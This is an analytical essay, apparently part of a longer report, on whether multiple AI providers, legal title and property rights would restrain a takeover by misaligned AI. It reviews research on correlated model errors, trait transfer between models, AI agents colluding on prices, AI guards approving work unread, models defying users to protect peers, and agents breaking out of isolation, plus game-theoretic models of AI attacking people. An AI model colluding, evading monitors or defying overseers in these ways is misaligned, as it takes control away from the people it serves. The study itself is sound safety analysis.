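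The two estimates count different things. Sensor Tower's shares match each chatbot's share of monthly users, so a person who opens Gemini once a month counts as much as one who uses ChatGPT all day. Graphite counted sessions. Economists often turn such shares into an effective number of firms, meaning the number of equal-sized firms that would make a market equally concentrated:

N = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + …)

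where each s is one firm's share. Sensor Tower's figures give about 3.3 providers and Graphite's about 1.5. Sessions are probably the better guide to dependence, since they reflect how much people use each service.

Business use seems more evenly spread, but the best-known figures come from investors. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 technology chiefs at very large companies and found that OpenAI received 56% of their spending on models, while 44% of the companies used Anthropic's, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. A Menlo Ventures survey of 500 American executives, reported by Aigazine, put Anthropic first in 2025 with 40% of use, followed by OpenAI with 27% and Google with 21%. Each firm has invested in the company that came first in its own survey.

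Even perfect market-share figures could be misleading. Suppose that all of a country's banks use one AI provider, all its hospitals another, and its power companies, police and tax offices one each. Each of the five providers might have a fifth of the market, but the failure of any one would still disable a whole sector. Assessing this risk requires knowing each provider's share within each essential service and how quickly the others could replace it there. These figures are much harder to find than chatbot rankings.

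### Open-weight models as a reserve

Skeptics can also point to open-weight models, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run. The developer cannot switch off those copies. The AI newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the provider's own service, and describes the field of open models as far more crowded. But it adds that use of open models is also very concentrated.

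The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which could serve as a reserve, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. The true lag may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on tests with public questions but 8–10 months on tests with private ones.

For most work, a lag of a few months hardly matters, and a hospital that lost its AI system could do very well with a model that far behind. The lag matters more in a contest, because a defender using the reserve model might face a misaligned one that is several months ahead. A government may also refuse to use a foreign model for policing or defence. Its reserve would then be the best domestic model, which may be further behind.

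A hospital can't fall back on a downloaded model until someone has connected it to the hospital's records, tested it, trained the staff and found enough chips and electricity to run it. Other providers were willing to replace Claude at the Pentagon from the first day, but the switch still took seven months. Open weights remove the worst case by ensuring that a replacement exists, but τ depends mainly on how much of this preparation a user has done beforehand.

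### What a shared flaw does to the odds

Suppose a country has five providers, and each has a probability of 0.1 of failing during some critical period. If the failures are independent, the probability that all five fail together is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or once in 100,000 cases. Now suppose the providers have a flaw in common, perhaps because they all used the same training method. With probability 0.02 the shared flaw makes all five fail at once. Otherwise each can still fail separately, with a probability of about 0.0816, which keeps its total at 0.1. The probability that all five fail becomes

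0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816⁵ ≈ 0.02

This happens in 2% of cases, about 2,000 times as often as before. But each provider is just as reliable, so an inspector who tested them one at a time would see no difference. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of providers.

| Providers | All fail, independent | All fail, shared flaw | At least one fails, independent | At least one fails, shared flaw |
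|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 27% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% | 41% | 36% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.0% | 65% | 58% |

If the providers have no shared flaw, each extra one cuts the risk of total failure tenfold. If they do share a flaw, the second provider lowers the risk a lot and the third lowers it a little, but adding more leaves it at 2%. Engineers call a failure caused by a shared flaw a common-cause failure. The Cloudflare outage that cut many people off from ChatGPT and Claude at the same time was a mild example.

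Having more providers also makes it more likely that at least one fails. If each provider independently has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of five fails is 41%. That added risk is worth taking if a failing provider can do only limited damage, as the skeptic claims. But it isn't if one misaligned model could seize power alone, because each new provider then adds another chance of a takeover.

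A takeover might instead need most of the providers but not all. The probability that at least three of the five fail is about 0.9% if they are independent and 2.5% with the shared flaw. The flaw therefore makes this outcome about three times as likely. The 2,000-fold increase applies only to takeovers that need every provider. The calculation also treats the five as equal. If one of them handles 81% of the work, as ChatGPT does by Graphite's count, its failure alone is close to a failure of all five.

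All these probabilities are invented. What the skeptic needs to know is how much of the real risk is shared.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have mostly studied this through wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Good models often agree because they are right, so the study considered only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On average they agreed 60% of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choice.

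Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more with one another, but so did accurate models that shared neither. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between one model from Google and one from the company Writer. Yet when both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, so a customer who bought both for safety would have gained almost nothing.

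Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the simplest version, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 82% agreement gives a score of zero. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each wrong answer. By this measure, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

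The same study tested models as judges of other models' answers, which is close to what an AI guard would have to do. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for how good those models were. For example, a large Qwen model passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. A judge that shares a model's misconception will mark the wrong answer as right. So buying a second model to watch the first may give less protection than it seems to, particularly if the two are alike.

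#### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Two students who have never met will both fail the hardest questions on an exam. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argued that much of the agreement between models may have this innocent explanation. They went back to the data that Kim and colleagues had used and applied a method from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct answer depends on the model's ability θ, the question's easiness d, and a, which reflects how well the question separates strong models from weak ones:

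P(correct) = Φ(a × θ + d)

Here Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into a probability. Once each question had its own difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

Their second experiment complicated this result. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked almost independent, because any question that all of them missed counted as hard. The correlation came back as they added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. Comparing only very similar models can therefore fail to reveal how similar they are. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so there is no single correct figure for how alike models are.

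This is a good objection to the claim that models copy each other's quirks, but it does less to support the skeptic's argument about takeover. The reason all five providers fail at once makes no difference to the calculation, because a situation too hard for every model is as much a common cause as a shared defect. The reason does matter when choosing a remedy, since better models would help with hard situations, whereas a shared blind spot calls for different models.

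Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, shows how little a second and third opinion might add. Spiro had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1–0.3 for typical human forecasters. With k forecasters whose errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts cuts random error as much as this many independent ones would:

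k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

The figure is probably too pessimistic, because a surprising event makes all forecasters err in the same direction. For example, two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias.

#### Can a buyer find models that fail separately?

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which models fail together. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then compressed the text with ordinary file-compression software. If two models' answers compress much better together than separately, the models probably put text together in similar ways. They also compressed scrambled versions of the answers to subtract any similarity that came only from using the same characters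 equally often. They used the remainder to estimate how different the processes behind the text were.

They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs that differed more by this measure failed together less often, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but statistically significant on only four. On a scale where zero means no more shared failure than chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different 0.086. Similarity in what the answers meant did not by itself predict shared failures, as the most and least similar pairs by that measure had almost identical scores.

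This helps the skeptics' case, because it suggests that a government could choose its backup by measurement instead of by brand. But the effect is modest. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict, and choosing among existing models cannot remove a weakness they all share.

All of these studies measured wrong answers, but a takeover would depend on the models' goals, and a test with an answer key cannot settle how correlated those are. Goals could be less correlated than errors, since companies give their models different instructions and personalities. They could also be more correlated, since companies use similar training methods that may reward the same bad habits.

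### Can one model pass a trait to another?

Providers now train their models partly on text that other models wrote, so a flaw in one model might spread to others. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed everything except the numbers. A second model trained on those sequences became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Misaligned behaviour could pass between models in the same way.

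This happened when both models had started from the same base model, the general-purpose model that developers adapt into finished products, but generally not when their base models differed. The explanation was that two copies of a base model begin with the same internal settings, so training one to imitate the other's output pushes those settings in the same direction, even when the output looks meaningless.

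If so, checking the training data will not reliably stop a trait from spreading among models built on the same base model, but the trait will not spread to models built on a different one. A skeptic could accept this, but would have to count base models rather than products. A company that sells ten assistants built on one base model has a single point of failure, however carefully it screens their training data.

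Later research disputed how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argued that it comes from LoRA, a technique that saves computation by training a small add-on to a model instead of the whole model. In the paper's tests, the effect disappeared when the entire model was retrained, and usually weakened or disappeared when the model's standing instructions were changed. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the amount of data matters too. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a fully retrained student model named the cat as its favourite 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest add-on did so 87% of the time. With far more data, which large developers have, full retraining also passed on the trait.

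Differences between models reduce the transfer of traits from teacher to student but don't always prevent it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested many pairs of small models and counted the students that picked up the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than any untreated student. When teacher and student were identical Pythia models, 97% of students did, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When teacher and student came from different families, 14% did, with a typical gain of 2.5 points. There were exceptions, including a gain of 61 points between two models that had started from different settings and read their training data in a different order.

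*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found that models from one family responded to each other's hidden signals, in clear contrast to models from different families. Hidden signals seem to pass between families more easily in ordinary prose than in numbers. Feng and colleagues review evidence that preferences have passed between families through everyday answers even after researchers removed every obvious mention of them, apparently because faint traces of meaning remained.

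So different base models considerably slow the spread of a trait but don't rule it out. The experiments mostly used simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, so they are weak evidence on whether a complicated goal could spread between models. They still give skeptics a reason to care where an open-weight reserve came from. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, which makes the open-weight model Kimi, of training on millions of Claude's answers. If the accusation is right, Kimi may be less independent of Claude than one would expect of a model from a different company in a different country.

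### When would AI systems collude?

If two models misread the same invoice, they have made a correlated error, even if they have never interacted. Errors like these could let a misaligned system get past its safeguards, but they don't amount to a takeover, because nothing directs them towards the same end. Collusion, by contrast, involves acting together, and systems with entirely different weaknesses can do it, just as rival companies with different products can fix prices.

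The best-known argument that people can prevent collusion comes from the engineer Eric Drexler. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) argues that people could safely use systems far more capable than themselves without trusting any one of them. His later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, describes an arrangement in which some AI systems compete to propose plans and others compete to find fault with them. People use this advice to choose a plan. Specialised systems then carry it out in small steps while others monitor the work and report to people. A conspiracy to pass a dishonest proposal would have to include every critic, because any one of them could expose it.

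According to Drexler, collusion is easier when the participants are few, resemble one another, talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is also easier when the scheme can survive a few defectors, and when everyone knows that these conditions hold. He thought designers could reverse all of these conditions with little sacrifice, because they have ordinary reasons to do so. Varied proposals give better answers, critics catch honest mistakes, and limited communication makes a system easier to manage.

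A common objection is that AI systems much smarter than their overseers would see reason to collude, even if they came from different providers. Their goals could differ as long as each system preferred a share of the gains from a takeover to remaining under human control. One reply is that they would still have to trust one another to keep the bargain, and that any tool that let one AI system check another's intentions would help human overseers do the same. An overseer could also pose as a fellow conspirator. This reply is persuasive for systems of roughly human ability, but less so for much more capable ones, which might coordinate in ways that overseers could not follow.

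The bigger difficulty with using Drexler's argument against the lowered-threshold thesis is that it shows at most that a safe arrangement exists, and a society is protected only if it uses one. Many companies now want AI agents that remember past work, exchange messages and code, and operate in teams, often with every member running on the same model. These choices make the agents more useful but also bring back most of the conditions on Drexler's list. A society can therefore become both more dependent on AI and easier to collude against.

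#### Which differences break collusion?

Experiments on price-fixing give some idea of which kinds of variety help. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week while both keep prices high. A seller that undercuts the other earns 16 that week, but then a permanent price war leaves both with 6 a week. If a seller values next week's money at a fraction δ of this week's, keeping prices high pays when

10 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 6 × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

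which works out to δ ≥ 0.6. A patient seller cooperates and an impatient one cheats. Cooperation also requires each seller to notice when the other cheats, so restricting what one of them can see should weaken it.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested these predictions with AI agents that repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. Most ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. The researchers did not tell the agents to collude.

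| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on its rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
| One language-model agent, one simpler learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

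Differences in patience, information and type of algorithm all weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed, which made their cooperation more stable. So a country that diversified by using large and small versions of one model would gain no protection against this kind of collusion. Adding agents helped only from the fourth onwards, and customers fared worse with three agents than with two.

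Price-fixing is a loose model of a takeover. Sellers meet every week and can punish a cheat the next time, whereas AI systems planning to seize power might get one attempt, with no later chance to punish a traitor. That should make them warier of each other. But they might also have far more to gain than sellers who fix prices for a 22% mark-up.

There are also signs that AI systems cooperate for reasons other than profit. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that leading models from American and Chinese companies would sometimes defy their users to protect another model. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test worked together to break into another company's systems, even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

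#### Guards that stop checking

*PROVE* mainly describes a less dramatic failure that may matter more for dependence. Two AI agents repeatedly did tasks and checked each other's work. They were supposed to accept work only after reading its complete record, but the record was too long to fit in a message, so they should always have refused. After each refusal, they learned whether the work had been correct, and 87% of the time it had been. If p is the probability that the work is correct, accepting it unread earned an average of 10p points and refusing earned 10 × (1 − p), so accepting scored higher whenever p was above one half.

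The agents never approved each other's work unread in the first round, but they began to do so as they learned that their partner was usually right. With one Qwen model, both agents did this in 65% of rounds. They had not conspired, and nothing in their instructions encouraged it. The better AI systems are at their work, the stronger this lesson becomes, so the competence that leads a society to depend on AI might also make its AI guards careless.

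Skeptics can point to the remedy. Luo and colleagues retrained the model by rewarding it for having seen the evidence instead of for guessing correctly, and the rate fell to 1% with no detectable loss of performance. The improvement held even when the agent's partner had not been retrained. But someone has to notice the problem before applying the remedy, and careless approval is hard to notice when the work is usually good.

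Governments could also give AI systems a reason to inform on each other. Competition authorities waive the fine for the first cartel member to confess. In a European case against truck makers, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposed similar rewards for the first AI agent to report a plot, along with agents whose only job is to inform on others. If Christiano is right that each system joins a rebellion only when it expects enough others to join, even a few likely informers could keep a rebellion from starting.

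But MAN had money to lose and could not quickly become a different company. Idowu and colleagues point out that people can copy, alter or restart an AI agent with almost no effort, so it may be unclear which agent should receive a reward or penalty. Rewarding an agent in a simulated market is also different from offering a misaligned system something it would prefer to a successful takeover.

### What kind of diversity does the argument need?

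The skeptic's argument relies on diversity to provide a replacement when a model fails, protect against shared flaws, and prevent collusion, but these require different kinds of diversity. Replacing a failed model requires a second one that users have already connected and tested, with enough computing capacity to carry the load. If the fault is an ordinary breakdown, the replacement could even come from the same lineage. Protection against a shared flaw requires a model with a different base and different training, ideally one shown by measurement to fail on different tasks. To prevent collusion, the systems should also differ in the information they have and in what their training rewards, and have few ways to communicate with each other.

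A welfare office, for instance, might use one company's model to decide claims and a model from a separate lineage to audit a sample of them. The auditor would see the claims and decisions but exchange no messages with the first model, and its training would have rewarded checking the evidence rather than agreeing. A third model would handle a small share of real claims every week, so that staff knew it could take over the rest. This arrangement would cost more than a single model and seem wasteful in most years, so an office under pressure to save money would be tempted to drop it.

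Where essential services are set up like this, having many providers is a strong reason to doubt that dependence makes a takeover much easier.

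## Do legal title and formal authority still bind AI systems that run infrastructure?

A welfare office with a backup AI model still needs someone with the right to order the switch. Skeptics of the lowered-threshold thesis point out that people keep such rights however much work they hand over. An electricity company that lets AI balance its grid still owns the grid. Its directors can cancel the software contract, and its shareholders can replace the directors. A supervisor can still revoke the licence of a bank that lets AI approve loans. A minister whose department runs on AI still signs the regulations, and courts can strike them down. The state can also tax the companies and send police into any of these organizations' buildings.

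Governments use these powers on essential services. On Friday, March 10, 2023, California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion in assets, and handed it to the federal agency that insures deposits. The bank opened on Monday under a chief executive the agency had chosen. The agency had also offered the staff 45 days' work at one and a half times their usual pay. In April 2022, Germany put Gazprom's German subsidiary under a government trustee, and the state later refilled the gas storage site that Gazprom had left almost empty.

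In both cases a legal order quickly changed who controlled an essential service. But both orders relied on employees who accepted their new bosses and on computers that followed the employees' instructions. If AI systems do the employees' work, the order will work only if those systems comply with it too.

### Who gets the money and gives the orders?

Tom Davidson argued in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that ownership would keep people economically powerful even if nobody would pay for their work. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can build more chips and run more copies until competition pushes those wages down to the cost of running a copy. If AI wages stayed high anyway, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

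The tax would go a long way if governments could collect it. Suppose AI systems earn a share a of all income, people earn the rest, and the government taxes AI income at rate t and pays out the proceeds. People then receive

1 − a × (1 − t)

If AI earns 90% of all income and a 50% tax on those earnings goes to people, people get 55% of all income. At that tax rate, their share can't fall below half, however much of the economy AI takes over.

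Competition might not threaten ownership either. A company can keep up with its rivals by letting its AI systems make money unsupervised while the profits still go to the owner. Davidson expects this to leave power with a few rich people and officials, since most people own little capital. He considers that a serious danger, but a different one from losing power to AI. He also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose control if their AI systems were aligned. There are only a few dozen of these leaders, and they could ask their AI systems for honest advice.

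A critic of Kulveit and colleagues similarly argued online that shareholders receive their companies' profits despite knowing little about what the companies do from day to day. The critic added that owners who dislike the results can put the AI to other uses, and that politicians can change a public system whose results are obviously terrible. The argument assumed that people could prevent serious lying by AI systems, that AI would not get strong legal rights before people could trust its goals, and that no war threatened to destroy humanity. Even the critic was unsure of the first assumption, and estimated a chance of perhaps 20% that AI capable of replacing people would scheme against them.

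The coauthor who replied agreed that AI systems would lack legal rights but expected them to gain the equivalent in practice, because competition would reward companies for handing decisions to them and supervision would be hard. The coauthor owned shares in companies but had little idea what those companies were doing, and suspected that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their own companies. An executive who found their company doing something harmful to stay competitive could stop it, but rivals would carry on.

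An AI system may not need legal rights to control property, because a willing person could let it use their name and bank account. A company might also serve this purpose. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law may already allow a company that has no members and is bound by its founding agreement to follow a program's decisions. A register of human owners and lawful companies would therefore be weak evidence that people were making the decisions.

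The skeptics' case is persuasive for AI that does what its owners want, but the lowered-threshold thesis is about misaligned AI. Davidson says wealth and formal power protect people much less if AI is misaligned. His argument about investment income, for example, explicitly assumes that misaligned systems don't sabotage it. Whether legal title would restrain a disobedient system depends on why people respect it.

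### Why does anyone obey a title?

On the evening of February 23, 1981, about 200 armed Civil Guards stormed the Spanish parliament, and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. Many other commanders waited to see what their colleagues would do. King Juan Carlos, commander-in-chief under the constitution, telephoned them. Shortly after one in the morning he appeared on television in uniform and announced that he had ordered the military to uphold the constitution. By the following afternoon the coup was over. The king had few troops of his own, but because of his title, each officer had a good idea of whom the others would obey.

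In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein similarly argue that law has force because it coordinates millions of people around shared expectations. A judge or police officer who departs from the law alone invites punishment and changes little, and changing everyone's expectations together takes a long time. Game theorists call such a rule a focal point, something people settle on because they expect others to settle on it too. Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. Salib and Goldstein expect that if it resisted being shut down, much of society, including the government, would side with the owner.

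Legal title and formal authority can be a real obstacle to a takeover. Suppose the AI system running a port tries to sell the cargo. It needs a bank to accept the payment, a haulier to collect the containers, and police to ignore the cargo's owners when they call. All of them have reason to refuse if they know the system has no right to sell. Even if the port depends heavily on its AI, the others can still refuse as long as they can act without that AI.

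People's respect for formal authority can also help an impostor. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee thought they were following the finance chief's instructions, as a loyal employee should. An AI system that drafts a director's orders and handles the director's messages could exploit the same loyalty without faking a video call.

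### An owner who can veto but doesn't know enough

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled a boss with formal authority and a subordinate who may know more. Their term for effective control was real authority. The two have to choose among several projects, some of them disastrous. The boss finds out which projects are good with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss knows, the boss chooses. If only the subordinate knows, the boss does best to approve whatever the subordinate recommends, because choosing blindly could be disastrous. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

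(1 − E) × e

Suppose the director of a grid company is competent to judge 10% of the grid's operating decisions, and the company's AI system is competent to judge 95%. The AI in effect makes about 86% of the decisions (0.9 × 0.95). The director could veto any of these but has no good reason to.

This arrangement works well if the two sides mostly want the same thing. Aghion and Tirole thought a boss might sensibly choose to know less to encourage a subordinate's initiative. They also showed that a boss with more subordinates tends to leave each one more real authority. A manager in charge of hundreds of AI agents would be an extreme case.

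The veto still sets a limit, because a subordinate cannot get approval for a plan that the boss thinks is worse than doing nothing. Dependence weakens this limit by making it more expensive to do nothing. A small extension of the model shows how. Say the AI proposes a plan that the director can't evaluate. The plan brings a gain B if the AI's aims match the company's and a loss H if they don't, and the director thinks they match with probability α. Refusing means running the grid without the AI, which costs D, the measure of dependence used earlier. The director should approve when

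α × B − (1 − α) × H > −D

Suppose B is $10 million and H is $90 million. If refusing costs nothing, the director should approve the plan only when the chance of a match is above 90%. If refusing costs $40 million, the threshold falls to 50%. If refusing costs $90 million, the director should approve at almost any chance of a match. The director's legal rights are the same in all three cases, yet in the last one the AI can get nearly anything approved. So dependence can make a veto useless without any change in the law. The company could make the veto useful again by lowering D, the cost of refusing, for example with a well-rehearsed fallback, or by paying independent engineers to check the plans.

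The sociologist Max Weber noticed the same problem in government. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he compared a politician facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts, and observed that officials add to their advantage by keeping what they know secret. He thought even an absolute monarch was powerless against officials' superior knowledge.

But Weber argued that being indispensable is not enough to give officials power. If it were, slaves would have held power in societies that lived on their labour. This supports the skeptic and fits the record of suppliers who never came to rule their customers. Weber also described the individual official as a small cog who depends on the organisation for a living and cannot stop or redirect it alone. But an AI system has no salary or pension to lose, and if copies of it work in every department, it may be able to stop much more of the government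 than any one official could.

### Would AI systems want property law for themselves?

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that if AI systems owned property under the same laws as people, they would have the same reason to leave people's property alone that the other 49 US states have to leave Alaska's alone. He puts Alaska's wealth at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights and would easily win a civil war. He thinks they don't seize this wealth mainly because everyone else would fear being next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing.

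This wouldn't require AI systems to like people or trade with them. Assadi thinks it would still work if people did no useful work and lived entirely off their investments. An AI system whose only goal was to get paperclips could earn money and buy them, which might be safer than revolting.

#### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein make a related argument with game theory. In their model, people and AI systems with conflicting goals each choose whether to attack. An attack by people includes shutting down AI systems or retraining them to have different goals. An attack by AI systems includes anything that permanently stops people from pursuing theirs. The payoffs under present law are:

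| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets more by attacking, whether the other side keeps the peace (5,000 instead of 3,000) or attacks (1,000 instead of 0). So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if both had kept the peace.

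A legal right not to be deleted might help a little. In the paper's example, AI systems with this right get 1,500 for obeying instead of 0, and people get 3,500 from exploiting them. AI systems then prefer obeying to fighting, which is worth 1,000 to them, and people prefer exploiting AI systems to leaving them alone, which is worth 3,000 to people. But the arrangement has to produce more than 4,000 in total, because AI systems need more than 1,000 from it and people need more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer from people to AI systems could satisfy both sides.

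Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AI systems the right to make contracts, along with the rights to own property and sue for damage, without which contracts would be of little use. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. An attack by either side would end all future trade. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

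They leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones, and suggest that including it would generally just require more trades. That understates the problem. If each trade is worth only a fraction δ of the one before, the total can never exceed

3 ÷ (1 − δ)

and it beats 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, this lets each side discount the future by about 20% a year. With one trade a week, the limit is about 3% a year. An AI system that expected its owner to replace it after 180 trades would count on earning only 540, unless its savings could go on serving its goals after it was gone.

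Trade also doesn't remove the danger that both sides attack out of fear. Call the total value of continued trade V, and let p be each side's confidence that the other will keep the peace. Keeping the peace is the better choice when

p × V > p × 5,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000

which works out to p > 1,000 ÷ (V − 4,000).

| Trades expected | Value of peace to each side (V) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
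| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

If trade is worth only slightly more than an attack, each side has to be almost certain that the other will cooperate. Salib and Goldstein think law could help here even if it can't change the payoffs, because granting AI systems rights would signal that people intend to cooperate. The signal would matter most in the upper rows of the table.

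All this requires people to have something that AI systems would buy. Salib and Goldstein think this could hold even if AI did every job better, as long as AI systems were short of something people don't use up, such as specialised chips. AI systems would then gain by hiring people for less valuable work. If they were short of energy, which people also need, they would gain more by taking it all and letting people starve.

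### What follows under present law?

AI systems don't have these rights now. Their owners may copy, change or delete them and keep whatever the systems earn. Some American states, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have barred AI from becoming a legal person. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi said that giving property to a current model like Claude 4.5 Opus would make little sense, and that he had in mind AI systems whose desires persist from one context to another.

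The skeptic therefore can't use either argument to show that property law restrains AI today. Salib and Goldstein come close to arguing the opposite. They think the threat of punishment can't make a misaligned system worse off if it already expects deletion, and that current law pushes humans and AI systems towards conflict. Judges and police use people's legal title to decide whose side to take, but that title also gives a misaligned AI system a reason to get rid of them.

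Even if governments adopted these proposals, the rights would mostly affect whether AI systems tried to take over, rather than the takeover threshold. The rights might raise the threshold for a joint takeover, because AI systems with property to protect could side with people against the plotters. They might also lower it by letting AI systems build up wealth.

Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all wealth and earn 10% a year on it, while people earn 5%, and both sides reinvest everything. AI would own half of all wealth after about 99 years. If AI earned 30% a year, it would take about 22. The high taxes that Davidson suggests could slow this down, but they would also leave AI systems with less to lose from a revolt. *Dos Capital*, a skeptical commentary on whether today's property rights would last, describes aggressive wealth taxes as the nice way of not respecting private property. Salib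 and Goldstein point out that governments rarely tax foreign companies so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because trading with them is useful. That restraint, like the rest of their argument, would depend on continued gains from trade.

### Property law that leaves people out

The essay *On Owning Galaxies*, aimed at people who expect shares in AI companies to make them unimaginably rich, objects that property has always rested on force. Property rights are entries in government databases, and the Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they could. Many AI systems might well find it better to respect each other's property than to fight, but they could do this without respecting people's. A very capable system might also persuade people to sign away everything they owned in valid contracts, without anyone breaking property law.

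The blogger Scott Alexander, whom the essay had mentioned as a possible target, defended the survival of money as one scenario among many. In that scenario, AI reliably follows its developer's published rules, including a rule against breaking the law. He wrote that if AI is misaligned, then obviously nobody gets anything. So even though Alexander defends property rights, he doesn't count on them to restrain misaligned AI.

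*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers Assadi's kind of argument more directly. The book predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI. The page argues that AI systems could rob people and still trust each other, just as nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen worries that the farmer will rob the neighbours. This is especially plausible if the systems could inspect each other's minds to check who was trustworthy. The page also describes an imaginary city where mice legally own most of the property and make the big decisions by running across a board. It predicts that the human residents would soon be in charge, even though nobody could say exactly when or how.

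History gives these replies some support. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. That same year Georgia began giving Cherokee land to its own citizens by lottery, and in 1838 the army started forcing most of the remaining Cherokee off it. Assadi argues that the removal harmed Americans because it made other tribes less willing to trust their promises. But the white Georgians who won land did not conclude that they would lose their own property next. Property remained secure enough for generations among the people whom the law protected.

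Assadi recognises that AI systems could settle on a rule that protects only AI. He doubts that they would naturally divide themselves from people if many different AI systems had developed within organisations that also employed people. He points out that Amazon is far more sophisticated than a small ice cream seller but doesn't seize the seller's stock. He also thinks that denying AI systems rights would make the line between them and people more obvious. A weaker AI system might reasonably worry that a rule excluding people would later exclude older models too. His argument is therefore plausible for a mixed society of AI systems with uneven abilities, but it offers little reassurance about a group of AI systems that trust one another and can easily tell who belongs.

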